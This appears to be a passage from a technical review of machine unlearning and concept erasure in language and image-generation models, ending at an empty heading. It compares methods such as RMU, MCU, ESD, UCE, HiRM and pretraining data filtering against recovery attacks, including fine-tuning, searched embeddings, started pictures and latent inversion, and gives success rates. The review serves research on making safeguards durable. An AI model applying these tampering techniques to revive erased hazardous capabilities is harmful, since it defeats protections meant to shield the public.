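After RAZOR, the model could seldom name a celebrity it had been trained to forget, but it usually said yes when a question included the name. It seems to have lost more of its ability to produce the name than to recognize the face. The yes-or-no results may exaggerate this difference, because a model inclined to say yes would get the same results. Hints such as the person's profession also helped the model before unlearning, so part of their effect may come from the text rather than from any memory of the face.

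HFRU, which several of the same researchers developed, did best on these questions. That fits the idea that a visual concept is best removed from the encoder that represents it. But most methods failed when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on pictures of the forgotten celebrities, labelled with the original model's answers. Fine-tuning on 1% of the forget set, roughly a dozen pictures, undid more than 80% of SLUG's forgetting. MMUnlearner was the most resistant, failing only when the fine-tuning used about half of the forget set.

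It is hard to tell how much of this was revival. The test used new pictures of the same three people, and a model with a good image encoder might learn three new faces from a few labelled pictures even if it had never seen them before. The experiment needed a control model that had never seen these people. It would also help to use Deeb and Roger's design, fine-tuning on two of the celebrities and testing on the third.

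Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned on up to 1,000 pictures of unrelated subjects, and the unlearned names did not return. However, the models also became steadily worse at naming the celebrities they were supposed to retain. This general decline could hide names that are still stored in the model, so the failed recovery is weak evidence for the unlearning methods, even though ten unrelated examples were enough to defeat RMU in 2024.

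### Why relearning is so fast

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on the geometry of the model's internal vectors. They ran the forget set through Llama 3.1 8B and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. A few components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

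They then measured how far unlearning moved the vectors along each component, and how much of that movement relearning reversed. Unlearning moved the vectors mostly along the dominant components. Fine-tuning on part of the forget set often reversed more than 90% of this movement, but much less of the movement along minor components. The pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and several other methods.

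A simplified model of training leads to the same result. If σ_k² is the variance along component k, the share of the change that T steps of relearning reverse is approximately

R_k = 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T),

where c is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the larger one, it has reversed only 2.3% along the smaller one, which would need 100 times as many steps to catch up.

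Dominant components represent what texts on a subject have in common, so nearly every training example pushes the vectors back in the same direction. Minor components represent details that differ from text to text, so the pushes from different examples largely cancel. This would explain why fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts restores others. The model still had the other facts but had lost a shared structure it needed to use them.

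The derivation treats the network as approximately linear around its starting weights and assumes that the relearning data have the same dominant components as the forget set. It also describes how vectors move, which is different from showing that facts return. A better test of the explanation is to change where unlearning acts and check whether the facts can still be recovered.

### Minor Component Unlearning

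Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant part of each vector before computing the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − Σ_k ⟨h, v_k⟩ v_k.

The sum covers the direction of the average vector and a chosen number of leading components v_k. With RMU, for example, the forget term becomes E ‖P(h(x)) − c·u‖². Moving a vector along a dominant component does not directly reduce this term, so training has to change the minor components.

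They tested it with Deeb and Roger's design on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and biology, which stand in for hazardous knowledge. They fine-tuned on 80% of the material and tested on the other 20%. MLP Breaking resembles circuit breaking but acts on the outputs of the network's feed-forward layers, where models are thought to store many facts. CIR, an earlier technique, filters common components out of the weight updates. SAM trains the model toward a solution that small weight changes do not disturb. The figures are the average probability, in percent, that a model gave to the correct answer, and guessing would yield 25.

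| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 57.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
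| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

Every method appeared to work right after unlearning, but they differed in how well their effects survived relearning. Gradient ascent and plain MLP Breaking lost nearly all their effect, and RMU lost most of it. With the combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU, the model's score stayed close to chance. The combination also barely affected general knowledge. On a broad test of academic subjects, the model scored 64.7 after the cybersecurity run, compared with 65.1 for the original model and 52.8 after RMU.

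MCU contributed less to lowering relearned scores than the paper's emphasis suggests. Without CIR, adding MCU to RMU or MLP Breaking lowered the score by 0.7 to 3.8 points. The large improvement came from CIR, which took MLP Breaking from 55.8 to 37.2 on cybersecurity, and adding MCU reduced it further to 31.6. Using SAM instead of MCU brought it down to 28.5, though SAM did worse on biology. The test sets were only a fifth of the material, about 41 questions on cybersecurity and 29 on biology, so a difference of three points is roughly one question.

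The evidence for the explanation itself is somewhat better. Xiao and colleagues repeated the cybersecurity experiment but removed 32 random directions, or 32 from the middle of the ranking, instead of the dominant ones. The relearned scores were 37.6 and 36.9, about the same as with CIR alone, so it matters which directions the method removes. MCU also lowered the relearned score on two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. When the researchers compared versions that had forgotten equally well, MCU still reduced the score from 38.9 to 32.6 on cybersecurity and from 29.6 to 25.4 on biology.

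Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at their own method. The attack trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. Under this attack, the combination with MCU reached only 28.7 on cybersecurity and 28.0 on biology. They describe the attack as strictly stronger than ordinary relearning, but on cybersecurity it recovered less than ordinary relearning did (31.6). The attack is useful only as a diagnostic, because an outsider who had the original model would not need to repair the unlearned one.

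If the facts are gone, Deeb and Roger's test should give scores this close to guessing. But these scores come from one kind of attack, which used a small amount of training text. By the formula above, further training still wears away a change along a minor component, though slowly, and an outsider with a large collection of texts on the subject could train for much longer. Xiao and colleagues argue that more training of this kind would not help the outsider, because the pushes along minor components cancel, but they did not test this at a larger scale. They also did not test adversarial prompts or quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision and has revived forgotten knowledge in other models. They did not include a model that never had the knowledge, so the results cannot establish that relearning now takes as much training as learning from scratch.

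### What suppression is still worth

Defenders of unlearning can accept most of this and reply that a safeguard can be useful without being permanent. Anyone can copy a prompt that gets around a safeguard, but fine-tuning requires the weights, suitable hardware, some data and some skill. Many people who might misuse a model lack at least one of these. If a better unlearning method forces them to collect more data or train for longer, fewer will succeed.

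Making a concept harder to restore offers limited protection for open-weight models, because one capable person can restore it and publish the result for everyone else to download. The protection therefore depends on how hard restoration is for the most capable person willing to share the result, not for the typical user. Making restoration harder may still delay that release, which is useful if other defences are improving.

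Defenders can also object that anyone who fine-tunes on the forgotten material must already have it, so recovering plain facts gives them little new. This objection applies to Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' relearning test. It does not apply to the tests by Deeb and Roger and by Łucki and colleagues, whose results should worry developers most because the model recovered knowledge that the fine-tuning data did not contain.

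A closed-weight provider is in a much better position because its customers cannot edit activations or freely fine-tune the model, so they are mostly limited to prompts. For such a provider, BLADE's 2–3% failure rate on forceful prompts is more relevant than its collapse after fine-tuning, although Łucki and colleagues' adapted prompts are a reason not to rely on a fixed set of tests.

Some providers do sell fine-tuning, but they run it themselves and can set the terms. Chen and colleagues analysed two ways to limit the damage to refusal training. A provider can mix examples of safe behaviour into the customer's data, which works better the more closely they resemble the original safety data. Or it can keep the weights within a distance ε of the safe model. The model's error on the safety data then satisfies

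G(new) ≤ G(safe) + Lε,

where G is the error above the lowest achievable and L measures how sharply that error can change near the safe model's weights. A small ε protects the refusals but also leaves the customer's model less room to learn. In experiments with Llama 2 7B, this limit on the weights restricted improvement on the new task more than mixing in safety data did. The experiments used general instructions as their safety data and measured prediction error, not refusals of harmful requests, so they support the mathematics more than any particular level of protection.

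A provider can enforce both limits on its customers, but not on someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own computer. The provider can also test every fine-tuned model for forgotten material before giving the customer access. Inspecting only the fine-tuning data is not enough, because harmless data can also revive the material.

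## Text-to-image models, where the text encoder is often frozen

Stable Diffusion uses one network, the text encoder, to interpret the prompt and another to generate the image. Most methods for erasing a concept, such as a painter's style, change the image-generating network and leave the text encoder frozen, though a recent one does the reverse.

### The parts of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion consists of three networks:

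- a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors;
- an autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and can turn a latent back into a picture;
- a denoiser, which starts from a latent of random noise and cleans it up over some tens of steps until it encodes a new picture.

Developers reuse the text encoder and the autoencoder mainly to save work. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the design, in which the denoiser runs on the latents of a pretrained autoencoder because this takes far less computation than working on pixels. Early versions use CLIP's pretrained text encoder, so only the denoiser has to learn to generate what the text vectors describe.

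At step t, the denoiser takes the current latent x_t and the text vectors c and predicts the noise in the latent, ε(x_t, c, t). It can also predict the noise for an empty prompt, ∅. The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's influence on the picture. Image generators usually make this difference several times larger so that the picture fits the prompt more closely, a technique called guidance.

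The text reaches the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies each text vector e by two matrices to get a key, W_K e, and a value, W_V e. The layer then compares the keys with a vector from each part of the picture. The more closely a key matches a part's vector, the more of that key's value the layer adds to that part.

### Where an erasure can act

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which turns the guidance around. It aims to make an image x less likely the more strongly the image shows the concept c:

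P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c|x)^η,

where η sets the strength. The noise that a denoiser predicts is proportional to the negative gradient of log P(x). By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log P(c|x) is the gradient of log P(x|c) minus that of log P(x). Putting these together gives the target for training:

ε* = ε_old(x_t, ∅, t) − η [ε_old(x_t, c, t) − ε_old(x_t, ∅, t)].

A copy of the denoiser learns to predict ε* when it receives the prompt c, while the original stays fixed as its teacher. If c is "Van Gogh", the new denoiser steers the image away from his style at the steps where the original steered towards it. The text encoder still produces the same vectors for his name. The objective covers only the denoiser's response to c, so it doesn't directly penalise drawing in his style in response to other inputs. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, and another, ESD-u,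 changes the denoiser more broadly.

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) presents a method, UCE, that needs no training loop. It replaces only the matrices W_K and W_V. For each of them, it finds the new matrix W that minimises

Σ_erase ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_keep ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖².

Here c_i might be the text vector for "Van Gogh" and c_i* the one for "art". The first sum makes the new matrix treat his name as the old one treated "art", and the second keeps its response to other listed concepts the same. Setting the derivative to zero gives

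W = (Σ_erase W_old c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_keep W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_erase c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_keep c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹.

UCE leaves the text encoder and all the other weights in the denoiser unchanged. The denoiser can still use the old keys and values for "Van Gogh" as it did before if another text vector produces them.

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, change the text encoder instead. Earlier researchers had traced visual attributes such as style to the first of its transformer blocks. When Lee and colleagues trained that block to disrupt its own output, unrelated pictures got much worse, probably because the early vectors contain features that many concepts share. Their method, HiRM, still changes only the first block but measures its success at the last one, where the encoder has combined those features into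 a complete meaning. For a prompt of T tokens that names the concept, it minimises

L = (1/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − k r_t‖²,

where h_t is the last block's vector for token t, r_t is a random vector of length 1 and k sets the target's length. The idea comes from RMU, the unlearning method for language models. Another version, HiRM-S, replaces the random targets with the encoder's vectors for a broader concept, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". The denoiser and autoencoder stay the same.

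Lee and colleagues compared the methods on a benchmark of 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier no longer found the erased concept, and the classifier's accuracy on pictures of other concepts of the same kind.

| Method | Style erased | Other styles kept | Object erased | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% |
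| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 94.3% | 39.4% |
| HiRM-S | 96.2% | 92.7% | 96.2% | 97.8% |

All three erase the concept about equally well when the prompt simply names it. HiRM-S does much less damage to similar concepts, even though it trains without a retain set.

### Steering away from a concept or losing the ability to draw it

A model that draws a field when asked for a dog may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or it may respond differently to the word "dog". *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. Destruction makes the model unlikely to generate the concept from any input. A model that avoids the concept can still draw it, but no longer does so in response to the prompt.

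They tested seven methods on ten objects and three painters' styles by trying other ways to make the models produce the erased concept. In one test, they searched for a text embedding that would make the erased model draw the concept. In another, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finished the picture. They also added extra noise at every step to produce a wider range of pictures, and kept the one that best matched the concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, with the accuracy for unrelated concepts in the last column.

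| Method | Plain prompt | Searched embedding | Started picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

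Gradient ascent trains the denoiser to do worse on pictures of the concept. The task-vector method first trains the denoiser to draw the concept better, then changes the weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

The methods perform similarly on plain prompts but differ on searched embeddings. UCE and ESD-x look like avoidance, since both change only how the denoiser responds to text, and a different text vector gets around the change. Gradient ascent looks most like destruction. Recovery from a started picture is less surprising because the picture already contains traces of the concept, but every method received the same kind of start, and gradient ascent completed only 3.2% of these pictures as the concept.

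Lu and colleagues also tracked what each model drew instead of the concept as the erasure got stronger. They expected a model to settle on a nearby subject if the concept had been destroyed, because guidance would still work, and to produce varied images like those from an empty prompt if it was only avoiding the concept. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended towards one consistent replacement, while ESD gave more variety. Lu and colleagues caution that avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement, so this test is only supporting evidence.

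Not all the methods fit into one class. The task-vector model resisted searched embeddings, but when Lu and colleagues masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, it filled the gap with a recognisable continuation. STEREO withstood the extra noise but completed 21.2% of the started pictures. The most resistant methods also did the most damage to other concepts, so part of their resistance may come from drawing everything less well. This cannot explain most of the resistance of gradient ascent, which still drew unrelated concepts correctly about half the time.

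### Inputs other than a prompt

Many people use image models to edit photographs or to draw a particular object from a few pictures of it, so they supply more than text. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested erasure with such inputs on ten everyday categories, including aeroplanes, cats and ships, and counted how often a detector found the erased object. The Receler method trains against adversarial prompts.

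| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Latent from a picture, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The unedited model scored 96.1% on plain prompts. Learning an embedding on the erased model requires its weights, and embeddings learned on the original model worked much less well. A company that keeps its erased model's weights private therefore gets some protection, at least against learned embeddings.

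The last row is weaker evidence than it appears. Weng and colleagues took a picture of the object, ran the denoising process backwards to find a latent that would produce it, and had the erased model generate an image from that latent. The latent already contains much of the picture, so even a model that had never seen an aeroplane might reproduce one this way. The result is therefore little evidence about what remains in the weights. A learned embedding holds far less detail, and the denoiser has to supply the rest. But people also use learned embeddings to make models generate unfamiliar objects, so both tests would benefit from a control model that was never trained on the object.

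Weng and colleagues propose IRECE, a defence that runs during image generation. It uses the cross-attention layers to locate the object in the partly denoised latent and replaces that region with noise. This cut the figures in the last row to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. IRECE does not change the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model themselves can leave it out.

### Fine-tuning on the erased concept

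In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tried to restore ten objects and five painters' styles by briefly fine-tuning models treated with ESD or UCE. One method applied DreamBooth, a technique normally used to teach a model a new subject, to a few pictures of the concept. The other reversed ESD's objective. A classifier's average accuracy on the ten objects was as follows:

| Erasure | Original model | After erasure | Reversed ESD | DreamBooth |
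|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Restoring one of the objects, a cassette player, took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card with either method.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the erased abilities had remained in the models. The speed fits that conclusion, but the experiment cannot distinguish revival from new learning, because DreamBooth can teach a model an object it has never seen. For styles, DreamBooth after ESD raised the average similarity between the pictures and a description of the style to 0.666, compared with only 0.219 for the original model, so fine-tuning must have done more than restore the old ability. The reversed objective brought the average back to 0.217, almost its original level, but it is unclear from the paper whether the training signal came from the erased model or the original one. If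 it came from the original, the erased model could have copied the ability back. The relearning criterion for removal requires a comparison with a model that never had the concept, which the experiment lacks.

UCE's average also combines very different results for individual objects. UCE had barely erased golf balls, which the model still drew correctly 68.5% of the time, and DreamBooth then reduced that accuracy to 15%. For chain saws, accuracy fell from 77.3% in the original model to 0% after UCE, then rose to 98.5% after DreamBooth.

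### Fine-tuning on an unrelated dog

Many people who download an image model want to teach it to draw their own pet or product. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ordinary use undoes the erasure of an unrelated concept. They fine-tuned erased models on four pictures of a dog, using DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, and called an erasure persistent if it survived this training. Pictures of a dog cannot teach a model to draw a gun, so if a model with guns erased draws them again, it must have kept the ability after the erasure.

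The table gives the share of prompts that produced a gun, first for plain prompts and then for adversarially optimised ones. Co-Erasing uses pictures as well as text to erase a concept, and ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning while erasing it. SHACE is Li and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Plain, before | Plain, after DreamBooth | Optimised, before | Optimised, after DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
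| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

The other two techniques usually revived erased concepts less. After LoRA, for example, ESD produced guns for 6% of plain prompts, although the rate for optimised prompts rose to 60%. A different set of adversarial prompts worked less often on ESD after fine-tuning than before. Van Gogh's style was harder to revive than guns. With ESD, DreamBooth raised the style's rate from 2% to 8% on plain prompts and from 16% to 26% on optimised ones, while UCE stayed at 2% on plain prompts. Most of the reported rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per test, so a difference of four points would be two pictures. The large increases for ESD and Co-Erasing are therefore much more reliable than the ranking of methods with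 similar scores.

### The stable-head explanation

Li and colleagues explain the revival by looking at attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, each of which has its own queries, keys and values. They fine-tuned the original model on five harmless subjects and measured how far each head's outputs changed. For each head, they found the eight directions along which its outputs varied most, before and after fine-tuning. With these directions as the columns of U₀ and U, the similarity is

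‖U₀ᵀU‖² / 8,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the directions span the same space and 0 if the two spaces are at right angles. The ranking also penalises heads whose outputs grow or shrink.

Some heads changed much less than others. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned erased models, the outputs of these stable heads ended up closer to the original model's than those of other heads did. They infer that fine-tuning keeps restoring the stable heads to their old role, so an erasure that relies on changing them will not last. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable cross-attention heads unchanged and relies on the rest for the erasure. Its training objective has the same form as ESD's, with extra steps to represent the concept more broadly.

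Leaving some attention heads unchanged clearly helps. When Li and colleagues let the erasure change every head, fine-tuning on the dog brought guns back for 34% of plain prompts, compared with 6% for SHACE, which leaves some heads unchanged. The evidence that those heads must be stable is much weaker.

| Heads left unchanged | Plain, before | Plain, after | Optimised, before | Optimised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
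| None | 0% | 34% | 4% | 44% |
| 30 most stable | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| 30 at random | 2% | 4% | 34% | 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0% | 4% | 28% | 38% |

On plain prompts, protecting random heads or even the least stable ones worked about as well as protecting the most stable ones. On optimised prompts, protecting the most stable heads gave by far the best final result, but most of the difference existed before fine-tuning. The increases after fine-tuning were 6, 8 and 10 points. Choosing stable heads seems to make the erasure stronger at the start, while most of the persistence may come from restricting which weights the erasure can change.

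Adding the protection to ordinary ESD gave a smaller benefit. After fine-tuning, the rate for plain prompts was 10% with the protection and 24% without it. For optimised prompts, it was 45% with the protection and 51% without it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE gives no general guarantee against someone who fine-tunes on the erased concept itself. It is therefore best suited to preventing users who only want to customise a model from accidentally reviving the concept.

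### What happens to related concepts

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, on 5,056 prompts that describe objects at different levels of detail, such as "vehicle", "car" and "small red car". After an object was erased, the models still drew it for 23–34% of prompts that named it alone or with attributes such as size and colour, compared with 93% before erasure. Accuracy on concepts that should have been preserved fell from 92% to 53–67%, most sharply for those closest to the erased concept. For example, erasing a blue couch also made the models fail to draw a blue chair.

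The methods did even worse with broad categories. After they erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced them 92–95% of the time, compared with 96% in the original model. Most of what they erased was the model's response to the word "vehicle". To remove a whole category, a developer apparently has to list its members. Saha and colleagues found that erasing the variants of an object one after another worked better than erasing them all at once.

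Attributes also moved to the wrong objects. When a prompt described an erased object with an attribute alongside an ordinary object, the ordinary object took on the attribute in 52–61% of pictures, compared with 35% before erasure. In one case, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird and no bench.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, explain some of this damage for UCE. UCE's formula finds the best compromise across all the listed concepts, so it may not preserve any of them exactly. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the edit changes the response to a concept that overlaps with the erased one. In the simplest case, where the edit penalises changes in every direction equally, a concept whose text vector has the same length as the erased one and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it has its key or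 value changed by 80% as much. Their own method requires zero change for every listed concept, but it can still change unlisted ones.

When erasing one concept weakens a neighbouring one, it is sometimes unclear whether that is a mistake. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also weaken Edvard Munch's, and whether the same should hold in reverse. A developer has to decide what counts as part of a style before anyone can measure whether an erasure removed too much.

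### Does changing the text encoder avoid the problem?

HiRM edits the text encoder, whereas the argument against adding safety afterwards assumes that the encoder stays unchanged. But HiRM leaves the denoiser, which generates the images, unchanged. Lee and colleagues present it as an advantage that their edited encoder also works in customised versions of Stable Diffusion without further training. Because the encoder can be swapped this easily, anyone with the model's weights can also put the original back. The original encoder, CLIP, is public, and the denoiser was trained on its vectors, so restoring it would bring back the old behaviour without any training.

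Flux, a newer model, adds another difficulty because it uses two text encoders, CLIP's and a language model called T5, and HiRM changes only CLIP's. Flux produced nudity for 87–88% of adversarial prompts designed to elicit it with the original CLIP encoder, and for 38–44% with the edited one. The unchanged T5 encoder may account for some of the remaining nudity. Combining the edited encoder with ESD worked better than either alone, reducing the rate to 4–13%, compared with 33–41% for ESD alone.

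A frozen text encoder also doesn't prevent a developer from removing a model's ability to draw something. The encoder can recognize a concept, in that it gives "Van Gogh" and "Rembrandt" different vectors, but it doesn't generate images. Gradient ascent left the encoder unchanged, and an embedding found by search still brought the erased concept back in only 0.6% of pictures. UCE and ESD-x are easy to get around because of what they leave in the denoiser. For generation, the argument's first premise should therefore be about the denoiser. It is not yet clear whether a developer can remove a concept from the denoiser without ruining much else. Gradient ascent came closest in these tests, but it did a lot of damage, and Lu and colleagues did not test whether the removal survives fine-tuning.

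HiRM makes more sense for a company that runs the model itself and accepts only text. Every request then passes through the edited encoder, which customers cannot replace. If customers can also upload pictures for editing, they can supply the concept through the latent, and the text encoder has much less control over the result.

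## Leaving the concept out of the pretraining data

Most of the recovery tests on unlearned language models and erased image models did not include a control model that was comparable but had never learned the concept. Filtering the pretraining data produces such a model if the filter misses nothing and the model cannot infer the concept from other text. Real filters miss some material, so researchers still have to test how much of the concept the model learned.

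### A filter for half a trillion tokens

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. They wanted the filtered models to lack "proxy knowledge", their term for biology that is fairly harmless in itself but related to what someone would need for a biological weapon. Their filter had three steps.

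1. Build a keyword list. A language model read 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as proxy material and listed scientific terms that seldom occur in ordinary text. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.
2. Search for the keywords. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the 410 million, went straight into the training data.
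3. Classify the rest. A small text classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the remaining documents in chunks. The researchers discarded a document if any chunk scored above a threshold.

The strong filter skips the third step and discards every document with two or more keywords. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final stage, which used more scientific and instructional text. The weak filter adds the classifier only in the final stage, which cut the share removed there to 5.0%. In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the proxy material, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy material, so the strong filter probably discarded a lot of ordinary biology and medicine.

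Even with the classifier in both stages, filtering used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The researchers replaced or repeated text to make up for what they had removed, so the filtered and unfiltered models all trained on 550 billion tokens.

The table shows results on proxy knowledge and general ability. MMLU is a broad test of academic subjects, and the last column averages it with three tests of language understanding and common sense. Guessing would score 25% on the first three tests.

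| Pretraining data | Proxy, multiple choice | Proxy, answers rated separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The questions come from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark that is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, and three other language models could all answer nearly a third of the questions from the answer choices alone. The researchers left those questions out of the multiple-choice test. In the second column of scores, the model rates each answer without seeing the others, so it can't use elimination. The filtered models score at about chance there, so much of their above-chance performance on multiple choice may come from test-taking skill. The unfiltered model had not learned much either,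 because the researchers stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full benchmark.

### Fine-tuning the filtered models

The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of proxy papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers also fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal state when it processes harmful material, quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge did not change. The models could hardly have learned the answers from these articles, so the circuit-broken model must have kept its knowledge, and the filtered models had little of it to recover.

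Ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics cards, so a lack of computing power would not stop a determined person. The researchers argue that data would be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. They acknowledge that nobody knows how the quality of such a collection affects what a model learns from it.

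Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that missing information explains the resistance. They found that the filtered model's advantage in recovery tests could disappear or reverse when they rewrote each model's weights without changing its behaviour. Their fine-tuning runs were far shorter than 10,000 steps, and their results do not show that the filtered model had the knowledge all along. But even a model that has the knowledge can relearn slowly because of how its weights are arranged, so slow relearning is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than fast relearning is that it was only suppressed.

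The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter with false information, but this failed. They had a language model rewrite the proxy papers in two ways and mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of training. One version contained plausible errors that a non-expert would miss, and the other was altered so heavily that it made little sense. The false papers slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests they raised the model's scores more often than they lowered them. The researchers suspect that the papers still made the model familiar with biological language, which helped it guess, and that papers rewritten one at a time did not give it a consistent set of false beliefs.

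### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A model trained without a fact can still use that fact when it appears in the prompt. To measure this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A search tool could supply the same kind of text, so a filtered model with web access may be able to use much of the knowledge that filtering kept out of its weights.

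How much this matters depends on what the model adds. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. However, a model might still help a reader who does not understand the paper.

Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when given the abstract, because circuit breaking interferes with how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. This makes it work better than filtering in this case. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model combined the two kinds of protection, and also helped against prompts that contained example questions with answers and against tampering with the model's activations. However, every combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract, because fine-tuning weakens circuit breaking and the abstract supplies the information that the filter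 removed.

A closed-weight provider can benefit from the model's ability to use supplied knowledge. The provider could give vetted biologists a version of the model connected to a database of sensitive papers and give everyone else the same model without the database.

### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves small pieces of unwanted text in the documents that remain. When Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of a collection of educational web pages, their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. About 77% of all pages contained at least one medical token, so many of the pages that weren't flagged also contained some medical text.

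Their alternative is to label each token. They took a language model whose internal features other researchers had already separated and described, picked out 600 features related to medicine, and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Neighbouring tokens got the same label if they activated any of the features, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" counts as medical, not just the last word. They then used these labels to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run, and ran it on the full collection.

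A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. A developer can use the labels for either loss masking or removal. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The text stays coherent, but the model can still learn something about a medical word from the ordinary words that follow it. Removal replaces each medical token with a meaningless placeholder, so the model never sees the word, but this leaves gaps in the sentences.

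Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When token filtering and document filtering reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering preserved more biology knowledge. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and their longer answers could be fluent but nonsensical. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

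### What a compute slowdown measures

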